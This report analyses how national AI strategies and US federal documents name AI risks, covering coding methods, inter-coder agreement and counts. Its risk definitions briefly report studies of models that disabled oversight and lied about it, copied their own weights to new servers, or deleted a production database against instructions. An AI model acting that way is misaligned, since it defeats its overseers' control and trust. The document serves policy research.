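# Which AI risks national strategies name, and which they leave out

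## National AI strategies, the six risks, and how a text is coded

A national AI strategy is a government document that deals only with artificial intelligence (AI) and covers a whole country. It may also be called an action plan, a strategic programme or a policy framework. In it, the government sets out what it wants from AI, how it plans to get it, and usually some principles it promises to respect. Many governments also name risks, including familiar ones such as biased decisions and leaks of personal data. As AI systems have begun to plan and act with little supervision, researchers have pressed governments to consider other risks, including systems that people can no longer control.

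Canada published what is widely regarded as the first national AI strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed that year. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies across 205 UN member and non-member states. The number of countries with one rose from 49 at the end of 2020 to 68 at the end of 2022 and 95 at the end of 2025, with another 30 strategies in preparation. They did not count digital strategies in which AI is one topic among several, or plans for one part of the state, such as Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service.

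Three other kinds of document are related to strategies. A law creates duties that regulators and courts can enforce, whereas a strategy announces intentions that the next government may drop. Laws can also name risks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, point out that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers must identify and report. A safety framework describes how an organisation will test AI for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Most come from companies, but Chinese state bodies also issue them. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. A governance report is an official or officially commissioned document on how AI should be governed that is neither a strategy nor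 a law. The *International AI Safety Report* is an example. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain initiated it, independent experts write it, and it makes no specific policy recommendations.

A document's type determines which risks a reader can fairly expect it to cover. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so they left out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered. This does not mean they think bias is harmless. The word "omission" is best kept for a risk missing from a document whose scope would have allowed it. Even then, absence alone does not show that the authors dismissed the risk, because they may have covered it elsewhere. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that AI strategies seldom set national security goals because governments often have a separate national security strategy.

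### Six risks and their near misses

This report uses bias and privacy as a baseline for comparing four risks of advanced AI: loss of control, deception by AI, autonomous replication and concentration of power. Each needs a definition, and each can be confused with passages that use the same vocabulary but concern something else.

Bias means that AI systems treat people unfairly or work worse for some groups. A face-recognition system that fails more often for people with dark skin is biased even if nobody intended it. A strategy that only sets inclusion as a goal does not count as naming bias, because a government can want rural regions to share in the gains from AI without having considered whether the systems discriminate.

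The privacy risk is that AI systems collect, leak or infer personal information. Data sovereignty, the wish to keep a country's data on domestic servers, is related but does not count as this risk. It protects the state against foreign suppliers but does little for a patient whose records a domestic hospital feeds into a model.

Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human control, with no clear way for people to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines it in almost the same words. It says people may cede control passively, or AI systems may actively undermine the measures that restrain them. Bengio and colleagues cover only the active route in their section on loss of control. A workable rule for coders is to count the passive route only when the text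 raises the prospect that people will not get control back. A warning that officials may trust software too much would not count.

Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on the definition. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues describe a coding system that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. This could count as loss of control under the European definition, but it would not under that of Bengio and colleagues, because people regained control easily.

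Endorsing human oversight as a principle does not count as naming loss of control, though the two are easily confused. A government can require a person to approve every automated refusal of a benefit claim only to protect claimants, not because it is worried about systems that nobody can stop. The word "control" is not reliable evidence either, because engineers use it for ordinary monitoring and correction.

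Deception by AI means an AI system misleading its developers, users or overseers. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models, told to reach a goal at all costs, disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Deepfakes, which are fabricated audio or video of people saying or doing things they never said or did, do not count because a person is using AI to deceive. A chatbot's factual errors do not count either, because deception requires a systematic pattern of producing false beliefs.

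Autonomous replication means an AI system copying itself and keeping itself running without human approval. Bengio and colleagues report at least one laboratory study in which a model was told that certain files were its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and copied them to new servers. Casper and Mindermann point to agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation, and they treat replication as a precursor that evaluators can measure before any full loss of control. Replication is easy to confuse with proliferation, in which people spread powerful models by downloading, copying and modifying them.

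Concentration of power means AI giving a few firms, states or individuals lasting control over others. It can happen while every system works as its operators intend, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out, which separates it from loss of control. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, break the extreme form into three conditions: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower a majority, and the arrangement becomes too entrenched for anyone to contest or reverse.

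Market concentration is a near miss that is harder to judge than deepfakes. Stead and Hobbs note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government that worries about this may be concerned only with prices and competition, or with its own dependence on foreign suppliers. Yet *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) makes a fair case that control over computing, data and models lets companies shape the conditions in which everyone else uses AI, which goes well beyond competition policy. Market concentration and foreign dependence are best recorded as narrower senses, under their own labels, with the full code reserved for passages about lasting control over others.

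Invented sentences of the kind a strategy might contain show where the lines fall.

| Risk | Names the risk | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | "Recruitment software may reject qualified women because past employers preferred men." | "Every region must share in the gains from AI." |
| Privacy | "Chatbots may reveal personal details from their training data." | "Government data must stay on servers in this country." |
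| Loss of control | "Highly capable systems may act against our wishes, and we may be unable to stop them." | "A human must review every automated decision on benefits." |
| Deception by AI | "A model may hide its real abilities from the people who test it." | "Criminals use deepfakes to impersonate bank staff." |
| Autonomous replication | "An AI agent may copy itself to other servers and keep running after a shutdown order." | "Dangerous models will spread once anyone can download them." |
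| Concentration of power | "Whoever controls the most advanced AI could put themselves beyond elections and courts for good." | "Three foreign firms supply most of our cloud computing." |

### How content analysis works

Content analysis means reading a set of texts by fixed rules and recording what each one does or does not contain. The researcher first decides which documents to include, and this choice affects the results. Faveri and Bhasin excluded countries whose strategies were not publicly accessible, along with 11 strategies in languages other than English. They counted each updated strategy as a separate document and coded 74 strategies in total. As a result, a country that often revises its strategy has more weight in their totals, and one that publishes only in a language other than English may not appear at all.

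Faveri and Bhasin built their codebook, the list of categories and rules, from the strategies themselves. They read every strategy, turned recurring patterns into categories, and then read every strategy again to see which categories it matched. For each match they copied the supporting passage into a spreadsheet, and they ended with a 1 for presence or a 0 for absence. The method is transparent, and the categories fit the material. But a risk that hardly any government raises is unlikely to become a category, and without a category the spreadsheet won't show that strategies leave it out.

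Identifying the risks that governments leave out requires a list that doesn't come from their own strategies. The best-developed source is a database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from existing classifications and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, coded as many risks as they could with it, and changed it wherever risks did not fit. Risks from the safety and failures of AI systems themselves were among the most common that did not fit, and they became the seventh domain, which now holds most of the risks related to loss of control.

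Other researchers have used the categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey that gathers expert judgement over repeated rounds. The 272 experts weighed 24 risks and placed the centralisation of power among the most important.

The six risks match the repository's subdomains unevenly. Bias corresponds to two subdomains, one for unfair discrimination and one for unequal performance across groups. Privacy has its own. Concentration of power shares a subdomain with the unfair distribution of benefits, so a passage about inequality may be coded the same way. Loss of control, deception and replication have no subdomains of their own. The entries on AI pursuing its own goals and on AI possessing dangerous capabilities both cover deception and self-proliferation, while passive loss of control is closer to a subdomain on human agency.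 A count by these categories can therefore measure how often governments raise dangerous capabilities in general, but someone has to reread the passages to find out whether they ever mention an AI system that lies to its testers or copies itself.

Slattery and colleagues reviewed risk classifications, nearly all by professional AI risk researchers, and found that they covered on average 8 of the 24 subdomains. A short list of risks in a national strategy is therefore normal, and the choice of risks is more informative than their number.

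### Breadth, depth and agreement between coders

Breadth is the share of documents in a set that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those that also set out measures against it. If 60 of 100 strategies mention bias and 45 of the 60 propose something to reduce it, breadth is 60 per cent and depth is 75 per cent. If 5 of the 100 mention loss of control and 4 of the 5 propose a measure, breadth is 5 per cent and depth is 80 per cent. The second depth figure rests on only five documents, so judging differently whether one of them proposes a measure would change it by 20 points. Some researchers grade each document's coverage instead of answering yes or no, as in a three-point scale applied to United States federal documents.

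None of these figures means much if two careful readers would code the same text differently. The usual check is to have two people code the same documents independently and compare. The simplest measure is the percentage of documents on which they agree, but this flatters coders when a risk is rare, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time by luck. Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, the statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

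κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each coder says yes. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Take two coders and 100 strategies, with these invented results:

| | Bias | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Both say the strategy names it | 47 | 4 |
| Only the first coder says so | 3 | 3 |
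| Only the second coder says so | 3 | 3 |
| Both say it does not | 47 | 90 |

The coders agree on 94 documents in each column. For bias, each coder says yes half the time, so chance would make them agree on half the documents (0.5 × 0.5 for yes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for no). Kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.88. For loss of control, each coder says yes 7 times in 100, so chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 plus 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87, and kappa is 0.54. Kappa is lower here because at least one coder saw loss of control in 10 strategies, but both saw it in only 4.

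A kappa of 0.54 is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale but "weak" on McHugh's stricter one, according to *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study that compares these two common scales. Landis and Koch called their own cut-offs arbitrary, as *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes. Kappa can also be very low despite high agreement when nearly all answers are the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reached 97 per cent agreement on one item with a kappa of 0.027 (in a version of the statistic for more than two raters). For rarely named risks, then, neither percentage agreement nor kappa is enough without the underlying counts.

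Many studies don't calculate a kappa for agreement between coders. In the MIT repository, a single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way. When there is only one coder, recording the exact words of the passage and where they appear lets anyone check the decision.

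### Why counting keywords goes wrong

Searching 95 strategies for the phrase "loss of control" would not be a reliable way to code them, because the phrase has other meanings. Stix and colleagues found that it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path in aviation, the disappearance of radioactive material in the nuclear industry, and unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity. "Bias" is also a term for a type of parameter in a neural network. "Privacy" can refer to freedom from government surveillance or to a model leaking its training data, and Slattery and colleagues use it as their example of one name covering very different risks.

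Keyword searches also miss passages that describe a risk without its usual name, which is probably the worse error for a study of omissions. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the future of AI and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control, yet most of the works never used the phrase. Government drafters write for a general public, so they have even less reason to use it. Software can help find candidate passages, but a person still has to interpret them and read the documents that had no hits.

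### Five questions for each document

Comparing a British action plan with an Indian guideline or a Chinese safety framework takes the same questions in each case. For every document and each of the six risks, a coder records:

1. Whether the authors name the risk, judged by the definitions above and not by vocabulary.
2. In which words, so that others can check the judgement.
3. Where: in the preface, the summary, the body or an annex.
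4. Whether the passage is about AI itself or about the people who use it.
5. Whether a measure accompanies it.

Where a text names a risk matters because different people write different parts. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the foreword by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power, labour markets and human autonomy among the issues under review. The table of contents has sections on labour markets and human autonomy but none on concentration of power. A coder who read only the forewords would conclude that the report gives concentration of power more attention than its structure suggests.

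The fourth question is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, a distinction taken from a second classification in the repository. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42 per cent of the risks they coded to AI systems and 38 per cent to people, and put the rest under "other" because the source was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between the two. The answer determines whether a passage about deception counts. Concentration of power nearly always results from what people do with AI.

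A measure is an action directed at a specific risk, such as a test, a legal duty, a budget, or an institution responsible for it. A promise to develop AI responsibly does not count, because a strategy could make the same promise if the risk did not exist. If a strategy names a risk only to play it down, the coder still records the risk as named, without a measure, and copies the wording. Unlike an omission, such a passage shows that the writers considered the risk.

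### Net-benefit framing as a separate code

A text uses net-benefit framing if it presents AI as good on balance, so that the task of policy is to obtain the benefits and manage the harms. The text must treat the overall balance as settled, not just list benefits, though it may still discuss harms at length.

Governments that present AI as a net benefit may say less about loss of control or deception, but coders can only test this if they judge the framing without looking at the risks. If they label a strategy "net-benefit" because it names few risks, the finding that net-benefit strategies name few risks is circular. It is safer to judge the framing first, from the preface and the stated goals, or to have different people code the framing and the risks.

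A single document can also be both optimistic and frank about risk. In another foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the British minister Kanishka Narayan writes of building trust, enabling adoption and letting AI deliver prosperity. In the report itself, Bengio and colleagues devote a full section to loss of control and conclude that the technology's overall trajectory remains deeply uncertain. Narayan's foreword has net-benefit framing, but the report's conclusion does not. Casper and Mindermann go further in an agenda where loss of control is one of the priorities, arguing for safety research partly because trust would leave more room for innovation and help avoid a backlash.

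## How often 684 United States federal documents mention each risk

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) scored 684 United States federal documents against the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT repository. About one document in four mentions privacy, one in 18 mentions AI pursuing its own goals, and one in 33 mentions the centralisation of power. These figures fit the expectation that governments write more about familiar risks than about those of advanced AI, but the documents mention dangerous capabilities, a subdomain that includes deception and self-proliferation, more often than discrimination.

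Most of the 684 documents are laws, bills and regulations, and few are strategies. This limits what the numbers can show, as does the use of a language model to score the documents.

### What the archive holds

The documents come from the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), which the Emerging Technology Observatory runs at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues say they built it because no existing public collection of AI rules was systematic enough to study. It opened in July 2024 and holds laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address AI.

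Screeners reject a text that mentions AI only in passing, or only in the "findings" that open many bills in Congress. The archive would therefore exclude a bill that warned about uncontrollable AI in its findings but required nothing related to AI.

The archive also leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, but includes a federal regulation applying that act to discriminatory AI. Staff aim to collect every federal law and regulation on AI enacted or proposed since 2020, every executive order, and agency documents of wide interest. They add state and foreign texts only as they find them. Hung and colleagues kept the federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

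A "document" in AGORA can be a whole law or one section of a longer one. Recent National Defense Authorization Acts, which Congress passes every year to authorise military spending, contain scattered AI provisions, and archive staff enter each one separately. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counts 147 documents from laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and 111 of them come from these defence acts. One of those documents orders a pilot programme that uses AI to plan aerial refuelling.

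A section on refuelling has no reason to discuss the concentration of power, so leaving it out is not a meaningful omission. The documents in a collection like this would cover few risks even if the government worried a great deal about advanced AI. The percentages are therefore better for comparing one risk with another than for judging how seriously the government takes any of them.

### How a language model scored the documents

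The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository, worked with CSET to code the archive by machine. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to code more than 950 documents in a pilot. The MIT AI Risk Initiative published an update in April 2026 that covers more than 1,000 documents. Hung and colleagues drew the scores for their 684 documents from this project.

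The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on each subdomain. A score of 1 means that the document never mentions the risk. A score of 2, "minimal coverage", means that it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and gives no specific measures. A score of 3, "good coverage", requires comprehensive measures with clear procedures, which usually take at least a paragraph. The text has to address the risk itself. For example, describing an oversight board does not count as coverage of "governance failure" unless the drafters explain how such oversight might fail. Likewise, describing human oversight does not by itself count as coverage of loss of control.

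Breadth is the share of documents that score 2 or 3, and depth is the share that score 3. This definition of depth is stricter than counting every document that pairs the risk with a measure. The scale also has no score that fits a text with one short but specific measure, which is too concrete for a 2 and too thin for a 3, so the model has to choose between them.

### The counts

The twelve subdomains below include the five that federal documents mention most often and those closest to the six risks.

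| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities of AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 40.1% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
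| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12.3% | 32 | 38.1% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |

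No subdomain reaches a depth of 50 per cent. Most documents that mention a risk give it only a few sentences. The least mentioned subdomains are risks from interactions between AI systems, which nine documents mention, and the welfare of AI systems, which none mentions.

Almost five times as many documents mention privacy as mention AI pursuing its own goals, but documents that mention either risk are about equally likely to set out detailed measures for it (26.1 per cent for privacy and 26.3 per cent for AI pursuing its own goals). The second figure is fragile because it rests on 38 documents, and a different score for four of them would move it by more than ten percentage points. Still, it suggests that federal drafters do not treat AI pursuing its own goals as too speculative for rules.

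Only three subdomains have fewer mentions than the centralisation of power, and only one document gives it good coverage, although experts in the MIT Delphi survey placed it among the most important risks. Hung and colleagues suggest that official texts rarely address who gains and who loses from AI because these questions are hard to settle among so many affected parties.

They also argue that drafters mention a risk more readily when it fits an established regulatory category, as privacy and system security do. That explains the upper part of the table fairly well, but not why discrimination, which American law has addressed for decades, comes up in only 87 documents, 36 fewer than dangerous capabilities.

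### Why dangerous capabilities come up more often than discrimination

One likely reason is the archive's subject matter. Hung and colleagues also coded the documents by economic sector, and national security is the most common of the 14 sectors, with 415 documents. People who write defence legislation have good reason to discuss weapons and cyber-offence, but much less reason to discuss recruitment software.

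The exclusion of general laws probably affects the counts too. A legislator who thinks civil rights law already covers biased algorithms has no need to write a new AI bill, and the older law isn't counted. Low breadth for discrimination may therefore partly reflect protection in older laws. Hardly any older law deals with AI systems that deceive their testers, so any concern about them has to appear in new text, which the archive includes.

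Dangerous capabilities, mentioned in 123 documents, may not rank above bias. The repository divides bias into two subdomains, unfair discrimination with 87 documents and unequal performance with 84. Some documents mention both, but the published totals do not show how many, so the number that mention bias in either form could be anywhere from 87 to 171. If fewer than 48 documents mention both, bias ranks higher. The overlap is probably larger, since a drafter who worries about one form usually worries about the other.

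Even if it holds, it shows little about deception or autonomous replication, because these are only two of the eight abilities in the subdomain for dangerous capabilities, which covers abilities that could contribute to mass harm. The others include developing weapons, cyber-offence, political strategy and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. The harm may come from malicious people, misaligned AI or a plain failure, so a bill about human misuse, such as one meant to stop terrorists from designing a pathogen with a chatbot, would count. The subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons has a similar total, 112, and many of the same documents may be in both.

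AI pursuing its own goals, the other subdomain that covers deception and self-proliferation, adds at most 38 documents. If every passage on either risk went into one of these two subdomains, at most 161 documents, or 23.5 per cent, could name either risk. From the counts alone, the actual number could be zero, but reading the 161 documents to find out would be manageable.

Two subdomains partly cover loss of control, but both are too broad to measure it. "AI pursuing its own goals" includes any system that acts in conflict with ethical standards or its designers' intentions, even if people could easily switch it off. "Loss of human agency" includes people handing key decisions to AI, as well as people feeling disempowered or losing mental skills through relying on it. A bill to stop insurers from leaving claims entirely to software could plausibly count under the second subdomain, but a careful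 coder would not count it as loss of control. Together the two subdomains account for at most 102 of the 684 documents, or 14.9 per cent. The share that describes AI that people cannot bring back under control is probably much lower.

### How far to trust the scores

The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when it merely contains governance language, and that the scores show only broad patterns. In an earlier dashboard, the *AI Governance Map*, the initiative's researchers wrote that the model did not understand the "governance failure" subdomain well enough for its high rank to be usable. The rubric that Hung and colleagues describe has a rule against counting governance language as coverage of a risk, yet governance failure still comes second in their count and has one of the highest depths.

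The count for competitive dynamics looks doubtful for a similar reason. This subdomain covers developers or states that release unsafe systems because they are racing each other. That danger seems unlikely to appear in 251 federal documents, more than a third of the total. More likely, the model often counted mentions of the far more common wish to stay ahead of competitors.

Errors like these matter most for rarely mentioned risks. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model wrongly credited 3 in every 100 documents with mentioning a given risk. That would add about 20 false mentions, which would barely affect the count for system security but would make up almost the whole count for the centralisation of power. The real error rate for the centralisation of power may be much lower, because ordinary governance language does not much resemble a warning about concentrated power. The model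 may also have missed passages in unusual wording, which would make the count too low.

The comparison with human reviewers covered only six documents, too few to settle this. If the researchers had drawn the six at random from the 684, there would have been a 71 per cent chance that none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, and an 83 per cent chance that none mentioned the centralisation of power. They may have picked them for variety instead, but any six documents will contain few examples of a rare risk. Hung and colleagues list the reliance on machine classification among their study's limitations and call for more extensive validation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says on its project page that a systematic validation study is under way.

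Separate tags assigned by human annotators give some support for the top of the table. An AGORA annotator reads each document and decides which of 77 thematic tags apply, and a second annotator reviews the result. Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs tag the same 21 documents. Agreement was 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does but is more reliable when almost all the answers are the same. Agreement on individual tags ranged from 0.43 to 1. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports, in the second part of its analysis of enacted laws, that the most common risk tags were security, reliability and safety, in that order. Security and robustness also rank first and third in the model's count. The human annotators used a different list of risks, so their tags cannot be used to directly check the subdomains at the bottom of the table.

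The appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper swaps the definitions of fraud and of cyberattacks and weapons. If this is only a printing error, the table's counts are unaffected. If the model used the swapped definitions, the number for weapons and cyberattacks is 160, not 112.

### Bills, laws and orders count alike

The 684 documents include bills that never became law. Across the whole archive, the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that 43 per cent of the documents it classes as binding law are enacted, 46 per cent are defunct and the rest are still proposals. A single member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a passage on misaligned AI in a failed bill is evidence of one legislator's concern but little evidence of the government's position. Hung and colleagues therefore call their measure documentary attention.

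Of the 147 documents Congress has enacted, the Emerging Technology Observatory found that fewer mention any risk or harm than offer government support, convene stakeholders or build institutions. Its analysts tentatively read this as a sign that Congress cares more about harnessing AI than about its downsides. Hung and colleagues do not separate enacted from proposed texts in their totals for each risk, so the 38 mentions of AI pursuing its own goals could be mostly in bills that never passed, or mostly in laws and orders that bind federal agencies.

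Every document also has the same weight, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge, so a major executive order counts no more than the section on aerial refuelling. A national strategy with a whole chapter on loss of control would add one document to the count, and so would a bill that mentioned it in one sentence and never got out of committee.

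## What comparisons of national strategies have counted so far

National strategies are more uniform than the documents in the American archive, because each one is a government's plan for AI across a whole country. But none of the four main comparisons has a category for loss of control, deception by AI, autonomous replication or concentration of power, so none can show how often governments name these risks. Whether these omissions reflect the content of the strategies depends on how the researchers chose their categories.

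### Seventy-four strategies and 84 codes

Faveri and Bhasin, who coded the most strategies of the four, sorted their findings into goals, approaches (the means of reaching the goals) and principles. Their codebook has 22 broad codes, with 62 specific codes under them. For example, supporting national AI research is a broad approach, and increasing the number of skilled workers and graduate students is a specific code within it. Spain's 2024 strategy matched both because it describes joint research with companies, new university courses and training grants.

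| What the strategy contains | Strategies (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI as a principle | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity as a goal | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader as a goal | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

The figure for ethical use is high partly because the code is broad. It covers ten principles, including transparency, reliability and trust, and a government can endorse any of them without describing what might go wrong. More demanding principles, such as respect for human dignity or for diversity and inclusion, appear in fewer than 35 strategies. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without commitments to match.

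The 31 per cent figure for human rights covers only strategies that mention them among their goals. A separate code records human rights as a principle, so the share of governments that mention them anywhere is probably higher.

Several codes come near the four risks, including the principles "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks" and "Safe and Responsible AI" and the approach of ensuring safety and security. A broad code covers analysing emerging AI challenges, but its only two specific codes concern changes in the labour market and in society. A government that feared losing control of AI and one that only promised to test medical software could both get a 1 for addressing safety risks, so the totals would not distinguish them. Since Faveri and Bhasin copied out the passage behind every code, a researcher could check the safety passages for the four risks. That would take far less time than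 rereading 74 strategies, though it would miss any warning that matched no code.

Faveri and Bhasin's codebook has no category for bias. Its closest code, diversity and inclusion, is related but not the same. Governments do write about bias, though, and Faveri and Bhasin note that France's strategy calls for discrimination impact assessments. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, which covers 34 countries, includes bias among the components it uses to grade how governments deal with algorithms.

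This is probably because Faveri and Bhasin took their codes from the strategies but chose the three headings (goals, approaches and principles) beforehand. A passage about a risk is therefore recorded only if the government attaches one of these to it. The codes also fit the newest strategies less well. Faveri and Bhasin observe that recent plans give more weight to safety frameworks, and they suggest adding these to the codebook. Of their 74 strategies, 51 appeared before 2023, when governments held the first AI Safety Summit.

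### What a missing category can show

When researchers draw their categories from the strategies themselves, they tend not to create one for a risk that hardly any government raises, so a missing category is some evidence that few strategies mention that risk. If they fix the categories in advance, a missing one is no evidence about the strategies, because the categories don't depend on what governments wrote.

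As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks loss of control is equally likely to be common or rare in national strategies. Suppose also that researchers who draw their categories from the texts would give a common risk its own category half the time, and a rare one never. The category would then be missing half the time if loss of control were common and always if it were rare, so finding it missing moves the odds that the risk is rare from even to 2 to 1. If the researchers instead used a codebook fixed in advance without that category, it would be missing in both cases and the odds would stay even.

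Faveri and Bhasin's codebook has a code for privacy but none for bias. It may cover about half of the risks, though two cases are hardly enough to estimate a rate. The missing codes are weak evidence that governments seldom name the four risks. The low counts in the American documents are better evidence, because researchers searched them for each subdomain by name.

A fixed list can reveal what governments omit, as long as the omitted item is on the list. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) uses a map of the AI supply chain with 14 layers and 137 elements, each a position that a country can occupy. It checks which of these positions governments name in 117 policy documents from most of 47 countries and territories, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments tend to name end products such as large language models and overlook the materials,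 packaging and networking hardware behind them. Because the list was not drawn from the documents, a blank entry means that a government did not mention something that exists.

Their subject also overlaps with dependence on foreign suppliers, one of the narrower senses of concentration of power. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while production in Vietnam accounts for four.

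### What governments plan to do

Papyshev and Yarime (2023), in *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, also took their categories from the texts. They read 31 strategies published between 2017 and 2021 and sorted every passage about what the government would do into 13 functions of the state. Human capital, meaning the training and recruitment of skilled people, is the only function that appears in all 31. Ethics, research and regulation each appear in 24, and national security in eight.

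Papyshev and Yarime then ran topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each document as a mixture of those groups. The method doesn't take the words' meanings into account, so researchers have to interpret and name the groups. They settled on three topics because larger numbers were harder to interpret, and called them development, control and promotion.

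Each country is classified by the average of the two methods. In Lithuania's strategy, 20 per cent of the functions found by hand were development, 40 per cent control and 40 per cent promotion. The software's shares were 34, 29 and 35 per cent. The averages are 27, 34.5 and 37.5, so Lithuania narrowly counts as a promoter of AI. China, Japan, South Korea and Russia fall under development, most of the EU members in the sample under control, and Britain and the United States under promotion.

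"Control" here means the state's control over AI through ethics, regulation, data rules and security policy. It makes up 39 per cent of the collection, the largest share of the three, but that figure does not measure whether governments worry about losing control of AI. The researchers counted what governments do, so a warning about uncontrollable AI would have been counted only as part of a plan for ethics or regulation. The lack of a category for such warnings is therefore weak evidence that strategies leave them out, as it is with Faveri and Bhasin.

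Topic modelling is even less suited to finding rare risks. A paragraph about AI systems that deceive their testers would barely change the word patterns of 31 strategies, and it would not show up in a model with only three topics. Software does allow larger samples. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, analysed 213 documents from 54 countries by computer. Researchers at George Mason University found five topics in documents from 38 countries, with data and governance present in 30 of them, but a topic that broad does not help identify a specific risk.

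### Human rights as the yardstick

Two reviews come closer to counting risks because they examine how AI might affect people. Global Partners Digital, an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, produced both with a research group at Stanford University. The first was *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (2020). According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), it covered 30 states and two regional strategies, and the right to privacy came up most often, followed by equality and non-discrimination.

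Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021) wrote the second edition, which covers strategies that governments formally adopted before 1 March 2021. They took their categories from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two international covenants that followed it. Privacy and equality again came first and second. A majority of the strategies referred to human rights explicitly, though mostly in passing. Almost all called for reducing potential harms but largely failed to explain how, even where other parts of the same strategy were detailed.

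The ranking fits the expectation that governments name familiar risks most, but counting human rights issues favours that result. Privacy and equality are established rights, so they fit easily on the list. Concentration of power could appear under the right to take part in public affairs, and a warning that uncontrollable AI might kill people could appear under the right to life. An AI system that copies itself or lies to its testers does not obviously fall under any right. Bradley and colleagues did look beyond explicit mentions of rights, and noticed, for example, long discussions of the future of work that never mention a right to work. But they were still looking for human rights issues, so a risk's absence from their list does not show how often governments named it.

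They also found reasons why a strategy may leave out a subject its government cares about. Most of the strategies they read from the Indo-Pacific region mention ethical problems but leave ethical guidelines to a separate working group or document. European governments write less about human rights than about economic targets, perhaps because they assume that their commitment to EU documents is enough. Some governments may mention rights only to make a strategy look legitimate, and a count of mentions cannot separate these cases.

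Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, also chose their categories in advance, from theories of how states govern technology. They recorded 1,829 policy measures across the strategies of 22 countries and the EU, about 80 per strategy. Because they counted measures, their data would not include a danger that a government described without proposing any response. They also found that how seriously governments took public responsibility for AI was largely independent of whether they relied on markets, regulation or state investment, which bears on whether optimism about AI crowds out caution.

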